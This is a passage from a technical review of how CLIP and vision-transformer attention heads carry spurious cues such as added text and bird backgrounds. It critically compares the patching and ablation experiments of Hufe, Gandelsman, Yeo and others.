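Removing the heads restores between 60% and 73% of the accuracy lost to the words and barely changes accuracy on clean images. It also improves accuracy on images that were not used to choose the heads. On 1,000 photographs attacked with handwritten sticky notes, ViT-L's accuracy rose from 54.4% to 71.0%. In a CLIP model for skin lesions, added text reduced accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing the heads raised it to 81.4%.

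The edited models were worse at reading, scoring 8 to 30 percentage points lower on a word-recognition benchmark. This is good evidence that the heads carry the content of the word, since editing heads that only disturbed object recognition would not be expected to affect reading. It also means that the heads are "spurious" only when the task is to name the object.

Hufe and colleagues ablated the heads instead of patching them. They set the heads' outputs to zero only at the class token, so the heads could still pass information about the word to other positions. Patching in the heads' outputs from the unattacked original image would have removed only their response to the word, and the image pairs needed for this already exist. The paper also reports accuracy over whole datasets, not the number of images whose classification flipped.

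A second experiment adjusted the heads' attention instead of removing the heads. When a picture contains no text, these heads appear to place much of the class token's attention on the class token itself. Hufe and colleagues fixed that weight at values from 0 to 1 and scaled the weights on the image patches to fill the remainder. As the weight on the class token increased, the added word affected the prediction less. For one picture, the probabilities of "firearm" and "banana" were 3.2% and 96.8% at one setting and 75.4% and 24.6% at another. The picture's predicted label therefore changed, but the experiment adjusted the whole group of heads rather than a single head.

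### Image pairs in vision-language models

The most developed paired-image patching comes from work on vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, but the pairs in that work differ in the thing the question is about. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanesky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) took pairs of pictures from existing datasets, with labels that match in all but one element, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. The model chooses between a correct and an incorrect answer. They run it on the goat picture, copy in internal states from the puppy run, and measure how far the scores move back towards "puppy".

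They did this head by head in BLIP and LLaVA, on three datasets covering objects and actions, the states of objects (a "modern" building, for example) and facial expressions. They also ran a version that changed only the text of the question. They called a head "universal" if its effect was at least two standard deviations above the average across tasks, and found three such heads in BLIP. One links a word to the patches that show the object. Another mostly directs attention away from the object, and the third directs it away from a few uninformative patches that otherwise attract a lot of attention. In LLaVA, they found seven heads that mattered both when the picture changed and when the text changed, and all seven direct attention away from uninformative patches of this kind.

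In this design, exchanging the puppy for a goat changes the core feature rather than a spurious cue, so a head that restores "puppy" is doing what one would want. The backgrounds also vary within a pair, because the pictures are separate photographs with matching labels. Golovanesky and colleagues consider this harmless, citing earlier work in which vision transformers identified objects whatever the surroundings. That may be fair for their purpose, but someone studying background cues can't assume that the background doesn't affect the label, because that is what they are testing. Golovanesky and colleagues also patched in only one direction, and they measured score differences and probabilities, so the results don't show how many answers changed.

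Other work on vision-language models supplies what is missing, but in separate experiments. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) patches single heads in both directions and reports the share of examples whose top answer changes. A value of 0.33 means that patching the head changes a third of the answers, for instance from "red" to "blue" for a strawberry coloured blue. But it patches between two prompts for the same picture, one asking what is visible and the other what is usually true. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes pairs by mirroring photographs in which the answer is "left" or "right", which avoids pasting. However, it keeps only the pairs in which the model answers correctly for both images, which excludes the errors that a study of spurious cues needs to examine.

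### Patching tokens in vision transformers

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, come closest to the full design in an ordinary image classifier. Their experiment has matched pairs, patching in both directions and labels that flip, but it patches the vectors at chosen positions (tokens) instead of heads. Their model, a twelve-layer vision transformer trained to count black squares and rectangles on an empty background, reaches 100% accuracy on test images. Each object fills whole patches, so the experimenters know exactly which tokens belong to it.

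One image contains a square and a rectangle, and its partner contains only the square. Copying the rectangle's token into the partner changes the predicted count from 1 to 2, and copying the partner's empty token into the first image changes it from 2 to 1. Both work only in the early layers. Copying the class token also changes the count in both directions, but only in the last layers.

The result for the square is more surprising, because the square is the same object in the same place in both images. In the middle layers, moving its token from the two-object run into the one-object run raises the count to 2, and the reverse patch lowers it to 1. By that depth, the square's token contains some information about the rest of the image. This information is imprecise. Patching the rectangle's token from an image of three objects into an image with only the rectangle raised the count from 1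 to 2, but never to 3.

Huang and Chang saw the same pattern in the 20 pairs they checked. Their experiment shows that two-way patching between matched images can flip a vision transformer's label cleanly, and that information about a change can spread to parts of the picture that didn't change. But the pictures were synthetic and the changed object was exactly what the model should count, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a background flips a bird's label.

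In the same study, a probe predicted the count from the class token in the middle layers with over 90% accuracy, yet copying the class token at that depth did not change the prediction. Likewise, if a probe can detect the forest at some layer of the model's run on the mallard image, that is weak evidence that the forest affects the label through that layer.

Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, use token patching to map which parts of a picture support a class. For each patch of the original, they copy the activations of that patch and its immediate neighbours into a run on a blank image, over roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and record the class's score. They stop there because later layers mix the surroundings into every patch, which agrees with what happened to Huang and Chang's square.

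They judge the maps by hiding the pixels ranked most important first and tracking how fast the class score falls. For CLIP ViT-L, the area under the resulting curve was 34.4, against 44.3 for the best of nine earlier methods (lower is better). But for another model, DeiT3, an older method did better on the companion test, which starts from a blurred picture and reveals the important pixels first.

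A blank recipient removes the competition between bird and background. If Izadi and colleagues' method gave the trees behind the mallard a high score for "landbird", that would mean the trees can support the label when nothing else is present. With the mallard in the picture, the same trees might decide the label or make no difference to it. A lake donor is better for testing whether they do, and a blank image is better for finding which region to test.

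### The missing experiment

A search limited to work from 2025 onwards found no study that patches one spurious-cue head between paired images in a vision classifier and counts the labels that flip, so Bahador's statement about such flips still lacks a direct test. The closest single-head count comes from an ablation experiment. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that removing one head that attends to annotations on chest X-rays changed 10 of 200 labels.

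### Two comparisons from language models

Researchers have come closer to this design with text, where making a pair only requires changing a few words. The results below are about language models, and how far they carry over to images is an open question.

Eshuijs and colleagues (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, studied a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. Their cue is an actor's name, which an experimenter can change without changing the opinion in the review, just as one can change the lake in an image without changing the duck. They found specific heads that focus on the names and push the model towards a label before it has processed the whole review. Switching off selected heads reduced the model's reliance on the names. The result resembles the one for typographic heads in CLIP, where the remedy was also to deactivate heads.

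Gupta and colleagues use almost the same paired design as the one described above. Their models answer multiple-choice questions with and without a cue that points to a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B". They count an error as cue-caused if the model answers correctly without the cue but picks the suggested option with it. They replace a head's output at the last position of the cued prompt with its output on the uncued prompt, and count how many answers return to the correct option.

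In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, patching the eight best heads together reversed between 69% and 92% of the cue-caused errors, while random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. The heads also generalised across kinds of cue. When Gupta and colleagues chose heads using three of the four kinds, those heads still reversed 60% to 98% of the errors caused by the fourth, in the two models they tested this way.

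The results for smaller groups of heads are less clear. In Gemma-2-2b, patching three early heads that attend mostly to the letter of the suggested option reversed 17 of 76 errors (22%). Patching a random set of three heads from the same range of layers reversed 10. The early heads therefore reversed only seven more errors than the random heads, and the comparison used only one random set.

They also tested the effect's route by holding three later heads at their values under the cue. Patching the early heads then reversed only 1 error, so nearly all of their effect passes through the later heads. The number of errors reversed by patching the random set fell from 10 to 3 in the same test, so the later heads relay the influence of other heads too. A diagram of this model could accurately include an arrow from "reads the cue" to "writes the answer", but it would also need arrows for other heads.

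A head's attention was a poor guide to its effect. In two of the larger models, the heads that Gupta and colleagues identify as typically attending to the suggested letter produced almost no recovery when patched alone. This is a reason for caution about any vision study that ranks heads only by how much they attend to the cue.

One head in OLMo-2-7B supports the strong claim about single heads. Patching it alone reversed 63% of the cue-caused errors at one stage of the model's training and 53% at a later one. Replacing its output with an average was much less effective. It lowered the rate of cue-caused errors only from 58% to 48% and reduced accuracy on uncued questions. In the other four models tested with averaging, replacing the output of the best single head had almost no more effect than replacing that of a random head. So intervening on one head can reverse most cue-caused errors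 in one model and hardly any in others, and we can't predict from the language results which case a vision transformer would resemble.

Reducing attention to the cue also removed the benefit of correct cues. In Gemma-2-2b, cutting that attention to a tenth eliminated 75% of the errors that a wrong suggestion added and 76% of the accuracy that a correct suggestion added. The same should hold for a background head in a bird classifier, since most of the birds in its images appear on their usual background.

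### What pairing controls for, and what it cannot

Pairing removes the influence of everything the two images share. Mean-ablation could not separate the trees' contribution to the background head's score (−0.8) from that of the mallard's brown plumage (−0.3). If the same head scores +0.1 on the mallard on a lake, with +0.4 from the water and −0.3 from the plumage, the patch changes the margin by 1.2 and the plumage's contribution cancels. This assumes that the two contributions add, which is more plausible for a late head's score than for the computation upstream of it. The model also produced the donor output on an actual image of this bird, unlike an average or a zero.

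The images in a pair may still differ in more than the cue, usually because the cue was pasted in. Hufe and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell the attacked pictures from the originals, and it separated them perfectly. Yet it grouped many originals that contain real writing with the text-free pictures, so it had apparently learned traces of how the experimenters had added the text. A head could respond to such traces too. Hufe and colleagues have some evidence against this for the highest-scoring head in the smallest model. That head also attends strongly to patches in some of the unedited photographs, where they found watermarks and copyright tags when they checked by hand.

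The better-made pairs put the same kind of edit in both images. Both versions of a Waterbirds picture contain a pasted bird, so both have a similar cut edge. For typographic attacks, the donor could carry a neutral word in the same font and place, so that the pair differed only in what the word means. This would also control for the added text covering part of the picture. When Hufe and colleagues blurred the text in the attacked images, ViT-L's accuracy recovered to 75.1%, still almost 5 points below its accuracy on the originals. Some of the remaining loss may come from hidden parts of the object and some from text that the detector missed.

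Image generators can replace a background without a visible seam. Golovanesky and colleagues used one to turn a man sitting on sand into a man sitting on a chair, and the broad pattern of patching results across layers closely matched the pattern from real photographs. They warn that the generator sometimes introduces errors, such as extra fingers. Even a flawless edit can produce a combination rarely seen in photographs, such as a puffin in a bamboo forest, and a head may respond to that combination rather than to the bamboo.

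Some pairs have simpler faults. Gupta and colleagues found that for one kind of cue, the cued and uncued prompts were identical in 24% of pairs because a preprocessing step had removed the cue. Restricting the analysis to cue-caused errors excludes these pairs, since identical inputs can't produce different answers, but rates computed over all pairs still include them.

Even perfect pairs would leave one ambiguity, which Huang and Chang's square illustrates. The mallard's pixels are the same on the lake and in the forest, but by the middle layers the tokens over the mallard may differ. A head that attends only to the bird could therefore give different outputs for the two images, and patching it could flip the label. The flip would show that the head passes on the effect of the background, but not that it attends to the background. A search that ranks heads by their attention to the forest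 would miss this head.

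## Removing hand-labelled background heads from CLIP

Most of the evidence about background heads comes from experiments that remove several heads at once and measure accuracy, because nobody has yet counted how often patching a single head between paired images flips the classification. Gandelsman and colleagues started this work in 2023. They gave each late head in CLIP a list of text descriptions, picked out by hand the heads whose lists described places, and removed those heads' contributions on Waterbirds. In ViT-L, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.7% to 72.9% without retraining.

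They restricted the search to late heads because of an earlier test on ImageNet. When they replaced the direct contributions of all the MLPs with their averages, ViT-L's accuracy fell only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Doing the same to every attention layer except the last four also made little difference, but including those four reduced accuracy drastically. That left 64 heads to describe in ViT-L.

### How TextSpan describes a head

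Gandelsman and colleagues' algorithm, TextSpan, scores how well a sentence matches what a head adds for a given image by taking the inner product of the head's projected output and the sentence's text vector. It computes this score for every candidate sentence over a large set of images and selects the sentence whose scores vary most. For a head that responds to places, "Tranquil boating on a lake" would score high on some photographs and low on others. TextSpan would not select a sentence with the same score on every photograph, however high, because its scores would have no variance.

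The algorithm then subtracts the chosen sentence's direction from the head's outputs and from the remaining candidates, and repeats the search on what is left. Once a sentence about lakes is on the list, a second one about waterfronts has little left to explain. The goal is a set of sentences $\mathcal{T}$ that maximises the explained variance

$$V(\mathcal{T})=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\lVert \text{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}(c_k-\bar{c})\big\rVert^2$$

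where $c_k$ is the head's projected output on image $k$, $\bar{c}$ is its average over the $K$ images, and $\text{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}$ projects onto the space that the sentences' vectors span. No formula gives the best set directly, which is why TextSpan adds one sentence at a time.

Because the formula subtracts $\bar{c}$, the descriptions cover only how the head's output varies between images. This suits mean-ablation, which removes that variation and keeps the average. But TextSpan ranks directions by how much the output varies along them, and the top-ranked directions may have little to do with the choice between "waterbird" and "landbird".

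The candidates were 3,498 sentences from ChatGPT. Gandelsman and colleagues prompted it for general characteristics of images, then for more sentences of the kinds that had turned out to be useful, such as those about colours and letters. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) criticises this pool as small and says its sentences tend to summarise whole scenes and miss finer attributes.

To check the descriptions, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each late head's output with its projection onto 60 sentences and averaged out everything else in the model. ViT-L still reached 72.77% on ImageNet. This is weaker evidence for the wording than it looks, because *From Weights to Concepts* counts 64 independent directions in each of these heads, so almost any 60 different directions would cover most of a head's output. ChatGPT's sentences also gave higher accuracy than random directions at every list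 length tested, from 10 to 60, which is more informative.

### Choosing the heads and removing them

Gandelsman and colleagues read the lists and gave each head a role, which was easy for some heads. They called one a location head because its top five descriptions include "Urban park greenery", "Cozy home interior" and "Urban subway station". Another head's top five include the Arizona desert, Alberta and Seoul, so it is a geolocation head. For a second geolocation head, they traced the description "Photo taken in Paris, France" to the patches of a picture that showed the Eiffel Tower.

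Other lists are harder to label. The top five descriptions for one head in the last layer include "Intertwined tree branches", "Flowing water bodies" and "A meadow". None of these is exactly a location, but trees and water distinguish the two Waterbirds backgrounds. Another head in the same layer has both "ornate cathedral" and "Image with a seagull", so removing it might take away information about the bird as well as the place. Gandelsman and colleagues say they removed all the "geolocation" and "image-location" heads but don't say how many there were in each model, so readers can't tell how they decided cases like these.

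Gandelsman and colleagues chose the heads using only the text descriptions, without checking whether removing them raised accuracy on Waterbirds. An improvement there is therefore a fair test of the labels. Hufe and colleagues, by contrast, selected typographic heads partly by checking whether removing each one raised accuracy on attacked images.

Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated only the chosen heads' direct contributions. As a baseline, they removed ten random heads, repeated this five times, and reported the best result. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

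| CLIP model | Intact | Best of five random sets | Location heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 |
| ViT-L | 47.7 | 57.7 | 72.9 |
| ViT-H | 37.2 | 37.0 | 43.3 |

The chosen heads beat the best random set in all three models, by 5.2, 15.2 and 6.3 points. The paper's introduction cites only the 25-point gain on ViT-L, but the gains on the other two models were 11.9 and 6.1 points.

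### Why removing random heads helped ViT-L

Removing ten random heads raised ViT-L's worst-group accuracy by ten points, which is surprising if only the location heads carry background information. This may be partly because the baseline is the best of five random sets. The largest of five draws from a normal distribution averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If random removals had no effect on average but varied with a standard deviation of 8.6 points, the best of five would gain ten points on average. Gandelsman and colleagues report neither the average nor the spread, so we can't say what a typical random set does. Taking the best of five makes the baseline harder to beat, which counts in favour of the chosen heads. On ViT-H, even the best random set did slightly worse than the intact model.

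A random set can also include location heads. The paper does not specify which layers the random heads came from. If they came from the last four layers, and ten of the 64 heads there were location heads, then 84% of random sets would contain at least one and the average set would contain 1.6. In that case, some of the baseline's gain would come from the location heads the experiment was meant to isolate.

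The last possibility is that the edit makes the model slightly more likely to answer "landbird" regardless of the background. ViT-L's worst group is landbirds on water, more than half of which it labels as waterbirds, so any edit with this effect will improve accuracy on that group.

### How moving the boundary can raise worst-group accuracy

Suppose removing some heads adds the same number $\delta=-0.3$ to every image's margin, which is equivalent to moving the boundary between the classes. The margin of a sparrow on a lake falls from +0.2 to −0.1, and its label changes correctly to landbird. But the difference in margin between that image and one of the same sparrow in a forest is unchanged, so the model depends on the background as much as before.

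Mean-ablation can offset the classification margins when the average comes from different images than the test. For example, if a head's average score is −0.4 on ImageNet photographs and −0.1 on Waterbirds images, replacing its output with the ImageNet average shifts the Waterbirds margins by −0.3 on average. If the average were taken over the Waterbirds test images instead, the shifts would cancel over the dataset. Gandelsman and colleagues used ImageNet averages when they ablated whole layers, but they don't say which images they averaged over for Waterbirds.

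One caption in their appendix refers to "zeroing" the heads, although the main text describes mean-ablation. Zeroing would also remove each head's constant part, which could move the boundary further. *Debiasing CLIP* found no difference between the two kinds of ablation in its tests, so the discrepancy may not matter much.

Offsets can greatly change worst-group accuracy. Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, took trained convolutional networks and multiplied each class's score by a constant chosen using labelled validation images. With two classes, this moves the boundary without changing the network. Worst-group accuracy rose from 76.3% to 81.6% on Waterbirds and from 34.5% to 82.8% on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. Seo and Han also found that one common remedy, giving the rarer class more weight during training, gives a result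 they could match by rescaling an ordinary model's scores. Unlike CLIP, these networks learned their spurious cues from the benchmark's training set, but the arithmetic of rescaling is the same for any classifier.

An offset alone could not raise the worst-group accuracy of the intact CLIP ViT-L above 66.2%. The model correctly classifies 47.7% of landbirds on water and 66.2% of waterbirds on land, the two groups whose backgrounds are associated with the wrong class. Moving the boundary to favour "landbird" raises the first figure and lowers the second. If the margins in both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, the two figures would meet at about 57%.

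The random baseline reached 57.7% on ViT-L, so an offset could account for all of its gain. Removing the location heads reached 72.9%, which is higher than an offset could produce.

The same calculation gives about 55% for both of the other models, and their results are less impressive by this standard. Removing location heads brought worst-group accuracy to 57.5% for ViT-B, only slightly above that estimate, and to 43.3% for ViT-H, well below it. If the assumption about the margins is roughly right, moving the boundary would have improved ViT-H's worst-group accuracy far more than removing the heads did.

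### Which groups gained and which lost

Accuracy in all four groups is a better test, because an offset and a weaker background effect change it in different patterns. An offset towards "landbird" can raise accuracy only for landbirds and lower it only for waterbirds, whatever the background. An offset towards "waterbird" does the reverse. If the background has less influence, accuracy should rise in the two groups where it was misleading and fall or stay the same in the two where it was helpful. The table compares these predictions with the accuracies in Gandelsman and colleagues' appendix, before and after removing the location heads.

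| Group | Offset towards "landbird" | Weaker background effect | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | falls | falls | 86.1 → 80.5 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 69.8 → 62.3 |
| Waterbirds on land | falls | rises | 63.5 → 81.6 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
| Landbirds on water | rises | rises | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 71.0 → 87.9 |
| Landbirds on land | rises | falls | 96.1 → 94.3 | 94.8 → 94.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |

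In every model, accuracy rose for both waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. A constant offset can't raise both, so a moved boundary alone can't explain the improvement.

Removing the heads raised accuracy for waterbirds on land and lowered it for waterbirds on water in all three models, as expected if the water had been helping the models choose the right label. If the heads had only been adding noise, accuracy should have risen on both backgrounds. The drop on water was 5.6 points for ViT-B and 7.5 for ViT-H, but only 1.0 for ViT-L, so the evidence against the noise explanation is weaker for the model with the largest gain.

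ViT-H also shows signs of an offset. Its accuracy on landbirds improved on both backgrounds, while its average accuracy on waterbirds fell from 53.5% to 52.8%. The intact model already answered "landbird" too often, and removing the heads seems to have slightly strengthened that tendency while also weakening the background's effect. All of the gain in overall accuracy, from 77.0% to 84.1%, came from landbirds.

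The background still mattered after the removal. On ViT-L, the accuracy gap between landbirds on land and on water shrank from 47.1 to 22.0 points, and the corresponding gap for waterbirds shrank from 26.9 to 14.3. On ViT-B, the gap for waterbirds disappeared, but accuracy for landbirds was still 36.8 points lower on water than on land. These gaps only roughly measure how much a model uses the background. Accuracy for landbirds on land is already around 95%, so an offset that favours landbirds mainly raises their accuracy on water. This narrows the gap without changing how the model uses the background.

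The distribution of margins in each group would separate the two effects properly, but the paper reports only accuracies. It also gives no group accuracies for the random sets, so we can't check whether an offset explains the baseline's ten points on ViT-L. A simple control would be to use validation images to choose the best boundary for the intact and edited models separately, and then compare their worst-group accuracies. Any remaining advantage would have to come from something other than the boundary.

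The appendix also gives overall accuracies for ViT-B that don't match the table above, 76.7% before the removal and 83.8% after it. If each class is split evenly between the backgrounds, the table implies that the intact model averages 70.9% on landbirds and 74.8% on waterbirds. Its overall accuracy must lie between those two averages, so 76.7% is too high. The figure after the removal is too high for the same reason. The overall accuracies for ViT-L and ViT-H do fit their group figures.

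### From groups of heads to single heads

Removing the location heads raised ViT-L's overall accuracy from 73.1% to 84.2%. On the full Waterbirds test set of 5,794 images, that is about 640 more correct predictions, so the predicted label changed on at least that many images. But the location heads were all removed together, and some of these changes may have required removing several of them, as with the grebe's two cue heads.

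Gandelsman and colleagues wanted to know whether the text descriptions were good enough to guide a repair, and measuring accuracy by group was enough to test that. Their experiment shows only that several background heads together often decide a label, not how often one does so alone. They could have counted this using the direct effects they already had, without running the model again.

Gandelsman and colleagues list as a limitation that they study only direct effects. If an early head passes information about the forest to a late head that they would label "animals", removing the location heads does not block that information. This may be one reason the background still affected accuracy after the removal.

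They also acknowledge that many heads have no clear role, and offer three possible explanations. A head may not correspond to any coherent property, the pool of sentences may lack the right description, or several heads may have a coherent role only together. The last possibility is the biggest problem for single-head patching, because if several heads jointly represent the forest, replacing one of them tests only part of the representation.

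Later researchers have mostly objected to the hand labelling. *Debiasing CLIP* describes it as laborious and often inconclusive. In *Pruning the Paradox* (2025), ChatGPT assigns the labels after seeing five examples labelled by hand. *From Weights to Concepts* removes individual directions within heads instead of whole heads.

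## Finding spurious heads automatically

When people pick out background heads by reading their text descriptions, the choice depends on the reader. *Debiasing CLIP*, a 2025 preprint by Wei Jie Yeo and colleagues, replaces the reader with a rule called Locate-Then-Correct, which selects heads by comparing the images that CLIP classifies wrongly with those it classifies correctly. The rule finds heads that matter, but most of the reported improvement comes from a separate edit that does not change the spurious heads.

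### How Locate-Then-Correct finds heads

For each image, Yeo and colleagues first compute each head's contribution to the margin, which is how much the head favours one class over the other. They keep only the head with the largest contribution. A head's share of a set of images is the fraction on which it contributes most. Only a handful of late heads ever do, so every other head's share is zero.

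They compute the shares only on conflict images, where the background suits the other class (landbirds on water and waterbirds on land). On these images, a wrong label suggests that the background outweighed the bird, and a correct one suggests the reverse. A head counts as spurious when

$$p_h^{\text{wrong}}-p_h^{\text{right}}>\frac{1}{K}$$

where $p_h^{\text{wrong}}$ and $p_h^{\text{right}}$ are its shares of the wrongly and correctly classified conflict images, and $K$ is the number of heads that came top on at least one of them. Suppose ten heads did, so the threshold is 0.1. A head that came top on 45% of the wrong images and 15% of the right ones is spurious. A head with the opposite pattern is a class head, one that carries information about the bird.

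The preprint describes the contribution as favouring the predicted class in one passage and the true class in another. Only the predicted class makes sense with the counting step, because on a misclassified image a background head pushes the prediction away from the true class and would rarely be that class's top contributor.

Restricting the search to conflict images matters in the smallest model, ViT-B. When Yeo and colleagues ran the search on all images, it misidentified spurious heads as class heads, and the full procedure then reduced worst-group accuracy to 15%. In ViT-L, the search found the same heads with or without the restriction.

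Keeping only the top head on each image can hide other heads that contribute almost as much. The grebe's two cue heads contributed −0.6 each, but at most one of them can rank first on any image, and a head that always ranks a close second gets a share of zero.

The rule can also select a head that favours one class whatever the background. The search set has 4,795 images, the size of the Waterbirds training set, and 240 of them are conflict images. If the search set is the training set, 56 of the conflict images are waterbirds on land and 184 are landbirds on water. At the ViT-L accuracies that Gandelsman and colleagues published for those groups, CLIP would misclassify about 115 of the 240, and about 96 of those errors would be landbirds labelled "waterbird". Only about 37 of the 125 correct predictions would be "waterbird". A head that favoured "waterbird" equally on every image could therefore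 rank first far more often among the errors, even if it never responded to water.

### Ablating some heads and strengthening others

Yeo and colleagues then make two edits. They mean-ablate the spurious heads, and they strengthen the class heads. For the second edit, they ask GPT-4o to list visual differences between waterbirds and landbirds, encode each pair of answers with CLIP's text encoder, and take the normalised difference $u$ between the two vectors. They then replace a class head's output $z$ with

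$$z+\frac{\langle z,u\rangle}{\langle u,u\rangle}\,u$$

This doubles the part of the output along $u$ and leaves the rest unchanged. The preprint's example of a pair is "water background" and "land background". Using that pair would strengthen the cue in any head that carried some of it. The example may be a mistake, since the prompt is for true differences between the birds.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in percent. The last row is Yeo and colleagues' own repeat of the hand-labelled removal.

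| Edit | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 44.5 | 50.3 |
| Ablate spurious heads | 62.5 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Strengthen class heads | 67.3 | 72.9 | 69.7 |
| Both | 73.3 | 74.6 | 71.3 |
| Both, on random heads | 36.9 | 15.2 | 43.1 |
| Ablate hand-labelled heads | 62.3 | 61.8 | 58.7 |

Strengthening the class heads produces most of the gain. On ViT-L, it adds 28.4 points by itself, while ablation alone adds 7.3. Once the class heads are strengthened, ablation adds only 1.7 more points on ViT-L, but 6.0 on ViT-B.

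The two edits support different conclusions about a changed label. In the earlier example of three birds in a forest, the mallard itself contributed +0.8, and its margin was −0.2. Doubling the bird's contribution raises the margin to +0.6 and corrects the label, but the background head still contributes −1.1, so the model uses the forest as much as before. The same edit raises the gull's margin only from −1.3 to −1.0, so the gull stays misclassified, and lowers the sparrow's from −0.9 to −1.2, so the sparrow stays correctly classified. If strengthening the bird's contribution flips the label, the network's output included evidence about the bird that the other terms outweighed, but the flip doesn't show which of those terms was responsible.

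Yeo and colleagues also plot the margins for conflict images and for images on the usual background. On ViT-L and ViT-H, both distributions move towards the correct class. Removing the background's influence should have lowered the margins on the usual backgrounds, where that influence helps, so the plots are more consistent with stronger evidence from the birds than with weaker evidence from the scenery.

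The random-head control shows that the choice of heads matters, but because it applies both edits at once, it doesn't show how much ablating random heads alone would have helped or hurt. Strengthening a random set can double the output of a background head, much as the failed search on ViT-B did, and that may explain the fall to 15.2% on ViT-L.

The ablation result on ViT-L is still informative about single heads, because the search selects only one spurious head there. After the ablation, no group has accuracy below 51.8%, so the group that started at 44.5% gained at least 7.3 percentage points. Replacing one head's direct contribution with its average therefore corrected the labels of at least 7.3% of the images in that group, net of any it made wrong. This is evidence that one head can decide a label in CLIP, although the preprint doesn't identify the images and the ablation didn't recompute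 the later layers.

The abstracts of the preprint and the conference version, *Locate then Correct* (2026), both claim a worst-group gain of more than 50% over other methods that need no training. The preprint's gains over the intact model are 47%, 68% and 42% for the three sizes. The margin over the best competitor is much smaller. On ViT-L, a method that edits only the text vectors reaches 73.3%, 1.3 points below Locate-Then-Correct, although the same method falls to 18.1% on ViT-H.

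The competing methods don't use background labels for each image, so Yeo and colleagues also ran their method with labels that CLIP predicted. Worst-group accuracy was slightly higher than with the true labels on ViT-L (75.5%) and ViT-H (73.7%), but on ViT-B it dropped from 73.3% to 61.8%.

### Why the hand-labelled result shrank

Gandelsman and colleagues reported 72.9% on ViT-L after removing their location heads. (The result above for strengthening alone is also 72.9%, by coincidence.) The repeat of this experiment reached 61.8%, and *Debiasing CLIP* does not explain the difference.

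Part of the difference between the original results and the repeat existed before anyone removed a head. The intact ViT-L scored 47.7% in the original experiment and 44.5% in the repeat, and the intact ViT-H scored 37.2% and 50.3%, so the setups must have differed. One possible difference is the wording of the class texts, which in the repeat was "A photo of a [class]". Changing the wording changes the direction $w$ and therefore every margin, so it can move the boundary between the classes as well as change each head's contribution.

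The starting point doesn't explain the rest. The gain from removal shrank from 25.2 to 17.3 points on ViT-L, but it grew from 11.9 to 12.6 on ViT-B and from 6.1 to 8.4 on ViT-H. A generally weaker implementation should have reduced all three gains. A different choice of heads in ViT-L would fit this pattern, though that is a guess without both lists of heads. Yeo and colleagues warn that people reading the descriptions may disagree.

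The repeat also gives the fairest comparison between the two ways of choosing heads, because both use ablation in the same setup. The automatic search does about as well as the hand-labelled one on ViT-B, slightly better on ViT-H, and ten points worse on ViT-L. So for ablation, automation is useful more for saving labour than for finding better heads.

### Heads for the background and heads for its association with a class

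A head can respond to a lake in at least two ways that matter for the label. It can add a vector that points towards the text "water" or one that points towards the text "waterbird". Yeo and colleagues believe they found both kinds of head. They say the first encodes the background and the second encodes the background's association with a class of bird.

To find the first kind, the researchers had CLIP name the background instead of the bird and looked for the heads that contributed most to correct answers. In ViT-B, the top head for this task was L11H6 (layer 11, head 6, both counted from zero), whereas the search on bird labels had ranked L10H10 first. CLIP's accuracy at naming the background fell much more steeply when they ablated the background heads than when they ablated the association heads.

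In a further test, CLIP had to identify the bird and background together, using texts such as "A photo of a landbird on ocean". Ablating the association heads reduced performance only slightly. Yeo and colleagues argue that the drop would have been large if these heads carried information about both the bird and the background, so they must carry the link between the two.

The background could affect the bird label mainly through one head, while CLIP names the background mainly through another. Let $w_b$ be the difference between the text vectors for "water" and "land", just as $w$ is the difference for the two bird classes. Suppose one head's output on a forest photograph contributes −0.9 along $w$ and −0.1 along $w_b$, while another's contributes −0.2 and −1.3. Replacing the first could change the bird label and leave CLIP able to name the forest, and replacing the second would do the reverse.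 If someone patches the second head and the label stays "landbird", the forest may still have decided the label through the first head.

But the evidence for this division is weaker than it looks. Yeo and colleagues chose the background heads for their effect on naming the background, so we would expect removing them to damage that task most. The small drop in the combined task could mean that other heads carry the same information. And the search for association heads used only conflict images, in which every landbird is on water. A head that mistakes some sparrows for seabirds because of their shape would rank highest for the same errors as a head that responds to the water.

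That last possibility is plausible in ViT-L, where the TextSpan descriptions of the top association head, L23H14, include "An image with dogs", "Majestic soaring birds" and "Picture with boats". A person would probably call it a head for animals or objects. In ViT-B, the descriptions of the top association head include "Tranquil boating on a lake" and "Secluded beach cove", which sound like those of a location head.

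Yeo and colleagues also had a language model write captions for the images and estimated how much each word mattered to each set of heads. For the association heads, the important words were a mixture of birds and places ("beak", "warbler", "bamboo" and "lake" in ViT-L), while for the background heads they were almost all places. A head for the association should produce such a mixture, but so would a head with two unrelated responses.

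The results of removing hand-labelled heads also complicate the distinction between heads that only encode the background and heads that affect the bird label. The top background head in ViT-L is L22H2, which Gandelsman and colleagues had called a location head. In the repeat, removing location heads raised worst-group accuracy by 17.3 points, more than twice the gain from ablating L23H14. Removing them shouldn't have helped much if they only encoded the background, so at least some heads that a reader would label "location" must affect the bird label too, and the difference between the two kinds is probably one of degree.

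Paired images could settle most of this. If the same sparrow is pasted on a lake and in a forest, an association head's contribution along $w$ should change a lot and its contribution along $w_b$ only a little. For a head whose error comes from the sparrow's shape, neither contribution should change. An easier check would use the errors on ordinary backgrounds, where a head whose errors come from the bird should also rank at the top.

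### Gender heads

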